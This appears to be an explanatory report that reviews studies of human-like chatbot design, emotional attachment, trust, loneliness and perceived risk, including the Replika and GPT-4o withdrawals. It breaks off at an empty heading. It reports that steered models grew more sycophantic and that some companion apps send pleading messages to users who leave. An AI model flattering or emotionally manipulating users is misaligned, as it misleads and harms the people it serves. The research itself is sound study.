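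These percentages are rough because people often disagree about how to sort such answers. When two researchers independently sorted the same 100 answers, their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.28, partly because many categories were rare. A language model sorted the full set. Sorting errors could easily have changed whether perspective or speed ranked higher, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 32.1% and less than 0.5%. The first study also didn't compare the chatbot with another version, so we can't tell which features caused the high ratings.

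For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries and randomly assigned them to four versions of GPT-4o. The versions differed in two sets of features. "Design characteristics" included a human name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. "Conversational sociability" included warmth, empathy, friendly follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. The table shows how much more human-like each version seemed than the plainest one, in points on a five-point scale.

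| | Factual manner | Sociable manner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot emoji, neutral style | 0 (baseline) | 0.181 |
| Human name and emoji, informal style | 0.204 | 0.386 |

If the two sets of features had strengthened each other, the combined effect would have been larger than the sum of the separate effects. The difference was almost exactly zero:

0.386 − 0.204 − 0.181 = 0.001

But each set contained several features, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.204 came from the name and how much from, say, the emoji.

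People found the most human-like version more like a person. They also rated it higher on most of the other qualities, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. Participants could send some to the chatbot, the researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot chose how much to return. The amounts people sent to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. Across all the comparisons between versions, the data were 12 to 35 times as likely if design had no effect as if it had one. This is strong evidence that design didn't affect how much people sent, but participants knew that the chatbot's aim was to maximize its own points, so they could sensibly have kept their money while still believing what it told them about cooking. The more human-like designs did not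 raise participants' stated trust overall either.

People sent more messages to the most human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. That version also wrote more, although the researchers had not told it to, and this may partly explain the increase.

The results varied between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but a factual manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on culture, which is plausible but needs confirmation. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would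 be statistically significant by chance even if design had no effect. Perceived human-likeness rose significantly in only three countries (Brazil, Germany and the United States). A company launching in Japan should run its own test there rather than rely on this result to predict how people will respond.

Newer studies have begun to test the behaviours that make up a personality separately. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that when an AI made claims about its relationship with the user, Americans liked it less, found it less human-like and trusted it less, both emotionally and as a source of information. A chatbot that talks about friendship to match its marketing as a companion could therefore put customers off. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's attitude, authority and style of reasoning, in which authority and reasoning did not affect how much people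 trusted it.

### What speech adds

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used only text, so their results may not apply to a talking product. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested speech by having 2,165 Americans put the same 20 questions to an imitation chatbot with prewritten answers. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers, but half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Half saw "Here's what I found" and half saw "Here's what the system found".

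Adding speech made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate, although the answers were identical. The effect on human-likeness was small. With two groups of about equal size, an estimate in standard deviations follows from the published test statistic, *t*, and the total number of participants, *n*:

*d* ≈ 2*t*/√*n* = (2 × 3.85)/√2,165 ≈ 0.17

An experiment would need nearly 1,100 people to detect an effect of that size reliably.

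In the experiment, speech made the system seem more human-like but did not change how trustworthy people found it overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be or whether they intended to check the answers elsewhere. People who found the system more human-like did rate it as more trustworthy. A survey of users would have found the same link, and without the experiment, readers might have concluded that a human-like voice increases trust.

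The word "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert when the subject was medication and made career information seem more subjective. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 Americans from four generations. Adults aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human-like and less accurate than older people did. Speech raised both ratings in every generation, while "I" again had no overall effect.

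Other research supports the finding that speech makes AI seem more human. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic speech seems more human than text, even when listeners know it is artificial, and that it can be more persuasive. LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* describes a review of research and real cases, which concluded that more lifelike voices lead people to overestimate what a system can do. But adding a body may not strengthen the effect. In the small study *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for a voice alone and 7.05 for a voice with a visible virtual human.

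Voice products may be less accurate than text products, so their higher perceived accuracy could mislead customers. In tests reported in *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text. The best voice system completed 51% with clear audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. Newer voice systems may do better than these March 2026 results, and the tasks differed from Cohn's factual questions. An assessor should still test a product's voice mode separately, because customers may expect more from it than from text even if it performs worse.

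### OpenAI's warning about human-like speech

OpenAI itself warned that a human-like voice could mislead people in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a technical report on the model's safety published on August 8, nearly three months after the model's launch. In a section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", OpenAI writes that audio may make people more likely to attribute human traits to the model, and that a human-like voice may lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust" when the model makes things up. OpenAI adds that people might come to need less human contact, which could help those who are lonely but harm healthy relationships.

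At launch, OpenAI had presented the same features as reasons to use the product. In his blog post *GPT-4o*, Altman wrote that the new mode "feels like AI from the movies" and praised its "human-level response times and expressiveness". On its launch page, OpenAI gave the response times and mentioned laughter, singing and emotion. It acknowledged that audio brought "novel risks" and promised details in the system card, but the page did not mention emotional reliance.

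To its credit, OpenAI published the warning while the new voice mode was still in a limited trial, but viewers of the demo would have had to read a long technical report to find it. The demo also showed some of the model's limits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4 Omni's Voice Capabilities* reported that the model sometimes struggled to understand what users meant, though it handled the mistakes gracefully.

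The system card contains little evidence that the voice caused attachment. OpenAI reports that some testers used language suggesting a bond, such as "This is our last day together", and calls these cases apparently benign. That remark might have described the end of a test. OpenAI does not report whether people testing the model in text made similar remarks, and says the subject needs longer study.

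### Four weeks of text or voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study of this kind. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence, meaning a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

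| Difference from text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Minutes of use per day | +1.21 | +1.81 |

The first three rows compare people after adjusting for their earlier scores and how long they used the chatbot each day. Both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, contrary to what OpenAI's warning might suggest, and the engaging voice was associated with the least dependence. All these differences are tiny.

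Adjusting for daily use may also hide some of the harm. People used the voice versions for longer, and longer use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use. If a voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, comparing users with the same daily use removes that part of its effect. To estimate the total effect, an assessor should also compare the groups without the adjustment.

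Among heavier users, the advantages of voice shrank, and the neutral voice was linked to more problematic use and less time socializing with other people than text was. But Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to heavy use, so growing dependence may have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum the researchers asked for, and most had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who talk to an AI partner for hours.

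The text and voice versions also differed in what they said, as well as in sound, because the researchers gave the voice versions special instructions and kept ChatGPT's normal behaviour for the text version. Automated coding found empathy in 47% of the text version's messages, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. People may have disclosed more about themselves in text because its words were warmer or because typing is more private.

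Average loneliness fell during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused the fall. The choice of voice may deserve more attention than the trial gave it, because people who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16) than others. These differences are larger than any between voice and text in the table, but they come from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, so another trial would need to confirm them.

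### When a human name raises expectations

Companies have long given customer-service chatbots names and faces to make them friendlier, but customers can then expect too much and be disappointed. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested this in *Blame the Bot* with four experiments and an analysis of a phone company's records. When customers were already angry, a human-like chatbot lowered their satisfaction, their opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it again. In one comparison, described in NIM Marketing Intelligence Review's *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), angry customers rated the company 3.52 out of 7 after dealing with a bot called Jamie and 4.12 after a standard one. Customers who were not angry slightly preferred human-like bots, according to the American Marketing Association's *Blame the Bot*.

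The experiments also tested why this happened. Human-like features raised expectations of what the chatbot could do before the conversation began, and angry customers reacted more harshly when it fell short. The harsher reaction did not appear when the chatbot solved the problem or when the researchers lowered expectations beforehand. Companies can lower expectations by having a human-like bot play down its abilities. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) gives the example of Slack's chatbot, which told users "I'm still just a bot. Sorry!"

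Later experiments reached a different conclusion. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues had chatbots fail at booking restaurant tables and doctors' appointments. After a failure, customers were more inclined to avoid the brand if the chatbot had been less human-like. A friendly, sociable style also helped the human-like bots. Crolic and colleagues found the penalty for human-like chatbots among people who were angry before the conversation started. That may explain part of the disagreement, although a failed booking can make people angry too. The studies also measured different reactions. An assessor can't assume either result will hold for a new product and should test it with both calm and angry customers, including some whose problem the chatbot fails to solve.

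The phone company's records date from 2016 and 2017, when chatbots were far less capable. A human name may still raise expectations, but a chatbot that solves most problems will disappoint fewer people.

### Choosing between a laboratory and a field test

Laboratory tests are better than field tests at showing which feature matters, but worse at showing how much it matters to real customers. Cohn and colleagues could attribute the higher accuracy ratings to speech because everyone received the same answers to the same questions. But the participants did not need the medication they asked about, and someone deciding whether to take a tablet might check the answer more carefully. A first impression formed in a laboratory also may not last in daily use.

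Crolic and colleagues had data on 461,689 chatbot sessions with real customers, but the phone company's bot always had a human name and a cartoon face, so they couldn't compare it with a bot that lacked them. Instead, they counted how often customers used the bot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Angry customers who used the name more were less satisfied. But some may have typed it sarcastically, or because the conversation was already going badly. Customers rated only 7.5% of the sessions, and those who did may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

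A company that randomly gives real customers different versions of a product can still misjudge their effects if it surveys only those who keep using it. Suppose it gives 1,000 customers a plain voice and another 1,000 an expressive one, and 100 people in each group would become attached whichever voice they heard. After a month, 800 people still use the plain version, but only 500 still use the expressive one because the others found it irritating. If all the attached customers stay, they make up 12.5% of the remaining plain-voice users and 20% of the remaining expressive-voice users. The company might conclude that the expressive voice creates attachment, when it only drove away more of the customers who weren't attached. Surveying everyone who originally received each voice, including those who quit, would give the correct figure of 10% in both groups.

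## Measuring attachment over weeks and after a product changes

Attachment takes time to form, so a one-session experiment can easily miss it. A person may enjoy a product at first because it is new, find it dull by the tenth conversation, and still feel sad when the company shuts it down. Better evidence comes from trials that run for weeks and from what users write when a company changes a product they use every day. In one large trial, people who talked with a friendlier model for a month were sadder to lose it than people who had a colder one, although its appeal faded over the weeks and their mental health was no better.

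### Comparing measures of attachment

Psychologists look for four signs of attachment between people, and Harvard D3, a research institute, applies them to AI companions. Attached people stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort under stress, and draw enough security from them to cope with the rest of life. The last sign is a benefit, so a high attachment score does not necessarily mean harm.

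Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared people who had talked with a warm, personal "relationship-seeking" model to people who had talked with a cold, formal "relationship-avoiding" one. They used several measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100 except the goodbye measure.

| Measure | What participants rated or did | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
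|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood | Whether they felt connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Whether they wished to talk between sessions, and had used its information or advice | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI" | +2.47 |
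| Saying goodbye | Chose a farewell conversation at the end of the study | No reliable difference |
| Seeking AI company again | How likely they were to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Sadness at parting is the closest of these to what most people mean by attachment. Comfort with self-disclosure is a weaker sign, because it averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model. People may confide in a machine because it isn't a friend and won't gossip. The reliance score combines wanting more conversation with using advice, and someone can follow a chatbot's tip about sleep without missing the chatbot. An intention to seek AI company is only a prediction, and people often misjudge what they will do.

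The goodbye is a useful measure because it records what people did. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and they gave an average sadness rating of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once. But some may only have been polite, as people were to the computers in the Stanford experiments. Participants with the coldest version also said goodbye at high rates, and 15.8% of them felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% in any other group. A long farewell would be even harder to interpret in a commercial app that sends pleading messages to people who try to leave.

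The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session (odds ratio 2.02). If 44% of people said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies about 28% did after one session, so the share of people saying goodbye did not double.

### A month with five versions of one model

To vary the model's behaviour, Kirk and colleagues used a method that works like changing the dose of a medicine. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Using about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers trained another list of numbers, *v*, called a steering vector. Adding it to the numbers in one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely:

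steered numbers = original numbers + λ × *v*

The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at doses (λ) of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and at negative doses its replies were colder. At positive doses they contained more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been easier to give than steering, but also easier for users to override. In simulated tests, a request such as "act more like a tool" barely changed the manner of a steered model but had a large effect on models following written instructions. Steering also changed the model's sycophancy, or how much it told users what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial therefore can't show how much of the attachment came from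 friendliness and how much from flattery.

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, joined the month-long trial. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five levels, to personal subjects or debates about government policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within each.

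In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but they never found them more helpful. By the twentieth session, the gap in engagement had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose slightly for the others. A company that tests a new relationship-seeking personality in a single session is therefore likely to overestimate how much customers will like it a month later.

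Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and more steeply for friendlier ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good. The 6.04-point difference in the table is an average over four weeks. The trial is therefore better evidence that a friendly manner makes an ending sadder than that sadness builds steadily. People also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the friendlier versions.

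Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at the moderate level, λ = 0.5. The replies at λ = 1 seem to have put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the median one released in 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28. So ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, whether or not anyone advertised them as companions.

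After a month, loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression and general well-being did not differ reliably between people who used friendlier versions and those who used colder ones. People were in a slightly better mood straight after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not. This suggests that the gap arose more because emotional conversations failed to help than because they did direct harm, although the comparison with single-session users was not randomized.

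Participants rated the friendlier versions 14.48 points closer to a friend on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", though the average was still on the tool side. The difference appeared in the first week and then stayed steady, which is consistent with an effect of the design itself. Belief that AI assistants really are conscious, or can feel pleasure and pain, was 4.93 points higher after a month with a friendlier version. After a single session the difference was 0.88 points, which chance could explain, so this effect seems to depend more on exposure. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but belief that it has a mind had risen among people who had seen no advertisement for the product and knew they were talking to a machine.

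### From one person in 23 to a million users

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so the researchers also estimated whether each participant's liking for the model and sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more but were less sad to stop. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but were sadder to stop, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency.

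They then calculated the "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use to express how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, against 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. When people who discussed personal subjects with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one, there was one additional person for every 11, which implies roughly 27% against 18%.

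It is easy to apply these figures to a product with a million users:

1,000,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 43,500 additional people

1,000,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 90,900 additional people

Neither number is suitable for a press release or a complaint to a regulator. "Harm" here means that a person's liking fell while their sadness rose, which is not a diagnosis. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 5 to 8 would count, though they probably wouldn't consider themselves harmed. Because sadness rose mainly in the final week, the approaching end of the study may also have led some people to be counted as harmed.

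The comparison is also wrong for most products, because it is between a friendly model and a deliberately cold one, while a real company might be choosing between two fairly friendly ones. The estimates are imprecise, too. The first has a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which implies a 95% range from about zero to about 87,000 people in a million. For the second, the range is roughly 29,000 to 153,000.

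Real users also differ from study participants who are paid to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day. Some use a companion for hours and might be more vulnerable, while others would get bored and delete the app in the first week. An assessor can reasonably conclude that a friendly manner probably increases the risk of this pattern, and then measure how often it occurs among the product's customers.

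### When Replika removed erotic role-play

Companies have altered chatbots after users fell in love with them, an experiment researchers could not ethically run on thousands of people. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Luka, the app's maker, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, after weeks of protest, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

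De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The number of posts per day rose fourfold after the app update, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. Their daily averages imply that this share rose from about 25% to 38%, a much larger increase than over the same dates in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a later version of the research in which the share rose from 13% to 38%. The starting points probably differ because the researchers used different methods or dates, so neither figure is exact.

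Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), while posts mentioning a refund increased from 3 to 321. Some of the anger came from customers who had lost a feature they had paid for. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and that 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

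Grief and ordinary disappointment are hard to tell apart in a forum post. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing several things for ever. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (both near 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than their favourite brand (47) or any other technology, though less than a pet (75). An assessor who asked only about disappointment would have missed this difference. Luka's chief executive helped recruit these users through the company's forums, so they were probably more devoted than most.

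De Freitas and colleagues also tested Luka's remedy, which was to let users return to the old version. They asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 without the option to return and 39 with it. When nothing had changed, offering the option raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspicious. In another experiment, which borrowed from the plot of *Her*, people imagined that their companion had become able to talk to 8,000 others at once and was in love with 600 of them. They expected to mourn nearly twice as much as people told only that its language skills had improved (40 against 21), although both groups regarded the update as a technical improvement. These losses were imagined, and real ones may feel different.

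### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

Replika's users had signed up for a companion, but many people became attached to GPT-4o while using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Some users were already treating the change as a death. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

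On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Newer models now had controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure measures how often people selected the model rather than how attached they were to it, and OpenAI did not say whether it included users who had no access to GPT-4o. Business and education customers kept the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

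The headline of The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026) quoted a user as saying "I can't live like this". The protest against the retirement, under the hashtag #keep4o, was still going in October. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that people could run it themselves. OpenAI was also about to end developers' access to the earliest version, on October 23.

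Attachment was only one reason for the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026, collecting 61,846 posts, and found a similar mixture of affection, doubts about the replacement and complaints about how OpenAI had made its decisions. By then, users also objected that ChatGPT could switch models during an emotional conversation, whichever one they had selected, as OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025.

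Neither study can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT users. People who use a protest hashtag don't represent all users, and the posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. The same problem explains a contrast in *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), a summary of research on 137,154 posts. Emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, whereas OpenAI estimated emotional use at 1.9%. These figures could both be right, because a small share of conversations can produce a large share of complaints when a company withdraws a model that some people love.

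Users' descriptions of the new models are also poor evidence of what changed technically. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim on several generations of the model and concluded that empathy was not what changed. Users may have been reacting to different wording, stricter safety behaviour or the loss of a familiar partner. According to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), some users write instructions to keep a companion's behaviour stable, so they also lose some of their own work in an update.

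Public statements can understate attachment as well as exaggerate it. On July 15, 2026, at least two large Chinese chatbot platforms removed human-like characters that users had created, as new national rules on such services took effect that day. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost AI partners. One typed that she was on her way home and received a notice that the character no longer existed. But users campaigning against the removal said they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their intellectual property. An assessor who counted only words such as "love" and "grief" would have classed these users as unattached.

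Letting users return to the old product may help some of them but make it harder for others to let go. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that distress depends more on how people interpret a change than on the change itself. People who think the loss is reversible may keep trying to restore the old personality. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) instead proposes that companies design endings that give users closure and direct them towards other people.

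### Do companions make people less lonely?

Companion apps seem to comfort some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and greater well-being, and an experiment that provides causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. An assessor who records every sign of attachment as harm would miss these benefits.

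Studies that follow users for about a year are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link is weak. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which in turn went with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. The second survey measured all three at once, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to a chatbot.

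A study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users found a similar pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers compared posts from the year before and the year after each person first mentioned the app, and matched the users with similar people. The Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. But in interviews reported by HIIT, a Finnish research institute, companion users often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or a break-up. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for a break-up shortly before they downloaded Replika.

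Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from a chatbot.

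Of these participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, so the result is a warning about convenience more than about companionship. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up a technology may expect to feel more sociable.

| Study | Users | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Friendlier or colder AI | 4 weeks | No reliable difference in psychosocial health |
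| Zhao and colleagues | American ChatGPT users | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks, plus a follow-up | Less loneliness without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | More or less involved users | About 12 months | More involvement, slightly lower well-being |
| Aalto University | Replika users on Reddit | Similar people | A year before and after | More signs of loneliness |

The table also shows why a companion chatbot can ease loneliness in one study and not in another. For someone with nobody to talk to on a Sunday evening, a chatbot may be better than silence, and a short experiment will record the relief. Over a year, the same person might otherwise have joined a club or phoned a sister. Studies in which every group uses a chatbot, such as the voice trial by Fang and colleagues, can't show whether having one helps. A company that advertises its app as a cure for loneliness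 needs to compare users with people who don't use one, for as long as its customers normally stay.

### The missing link to advertising

No study appears to have randomly shown people companion advertising and then measured their attachment weeks later, so the claim that such advertising makes people attached is an inference from separate findings. None of the studies in this table changed what people heard about a product before using it. Kirk and colleagues varied a model's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues removed access, and Luka and OpenAI altered products whose users had seen the advertising long before. Chen and colleagues varied the message, and their companion video raised mind attribution, but they measured its effects in the same session.

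The closest evidence comes from the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* reports that posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT began to rise almost immediately after the launch. Altman posted "her" on launch day, but the new model also had a different manner, and the launch drew a great deal of press coverage. The rise could have come from the message, the model's design or both.

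Comparing Replika with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of marketing either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports stronger signs of loss among Replika users than among ChatGPT users. Luka had promised Replika customers a companion "who cares", while OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant. But the difference could also arise because Luka removed a sexual feature without warning, while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, or because the two apps attract different people.

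Companion advertising could also raise the average attachment among a product's users without making anyone more attached, by attracting lonely people who would have bonded with any chatbot. To separate this effect from the effect of the message itself, a company could show half of a large audience a companion advert and the other half a plain one, and record who signs up. It could then recruit a new group who have already agreed to try the app, randomly show each person one of the two adverts, and give them all an identical product for at least four weeks. Any difference in attachment between people in the new group who saw different adverts would have to come from the message, provided the company also surveyed everyone who had stopped using the app.

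## Measuring how risky the product seems to users

Customers can grow attached to a product and still think it dangerous, so an assessor has to measure perceived risk separately from attachment. Experiments only partly support critics' worry that human-like presentation makes AI seem safer than it is. Human-like machines have seemed safer to some people and riskier to others, and the result depends on which risk the researchers asked about.

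### Three risks that surveys merge

The question "How risky is this chatbot?" could refer to at least three kinds of risk. Answer risk is the risk of following one piece of the chatbot's advice. Product risk is the risk of using the product at all, including loss of privacy or dependence on it. Societal risk is the harm that AI in general might do, for instance by taking jobs.

| Risk | A question that would measure it | What an assessor could check the answer against |
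|---|---|---|
| Answer risk | If you followed this advice, how likely would you be to lose money? | Tests of the product on similar questions |
| Product risk | How likely is the company to share what you tell the app? | The company's data practices, or studies that follow users |
| Societal risk | How likely is AI to do serious harm to society? | Forecasts, which disagree |

Suppose a company advertises an AI financial adviser that "remembers everything you tell it". Customers may expect better advice but worry more about privacy, while their fear for people's jobs stays the same. If a survey asked only one question about risk, the first two changes could cancel out and make the advert seem to have had no effect. National surveys of concern about AI mostly measure societal risk, as did the questions that followed Hou and colleagues' risk-focused text, so neither can show whether people would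 trust a particular chatbot with their savings.

### A chatbot that recommends investments

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured how risky a chatbot's answer seemed to users, using a mock financial adviser. They recruited 1,430 people through Prolific, over 90% of them American, and analysed the 1,256 who passed attention checks. Each person asked the chatbot how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight versions of the chatbot. Each version had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a friendly or a procedural manner.

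Afterwards, people used seven-point scales to rate how human-like the chatbot was, how much they trusted it, how much they knew about investing and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. The researchers measured cognitive trust, based on competence, separately from affective trust, based on warmth.

The friendly manner raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points and the photograph raised it by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference (0.01). None of these features reliably changed either kind of trust. Each comparison had about 628 people per side, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, so a large effect on trust is unlikely. The researchers do not report whether the features changed perceived risk.

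Their main analysis instead compares people by how human-like they found the chatbot, regardless of which version they used. After adjusting for age, gender, education and income, people who found it one point more human-like rated the recommendation 0.084 points *riskier*. Switching from the most machine-like version to the most human-like one raised perceived human-likeness by 0.57 points. If human-likeness caused the difference in risk ratings, that switch would raise perceived risk by only about 0.05 points.

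### What the mediation analysis shows

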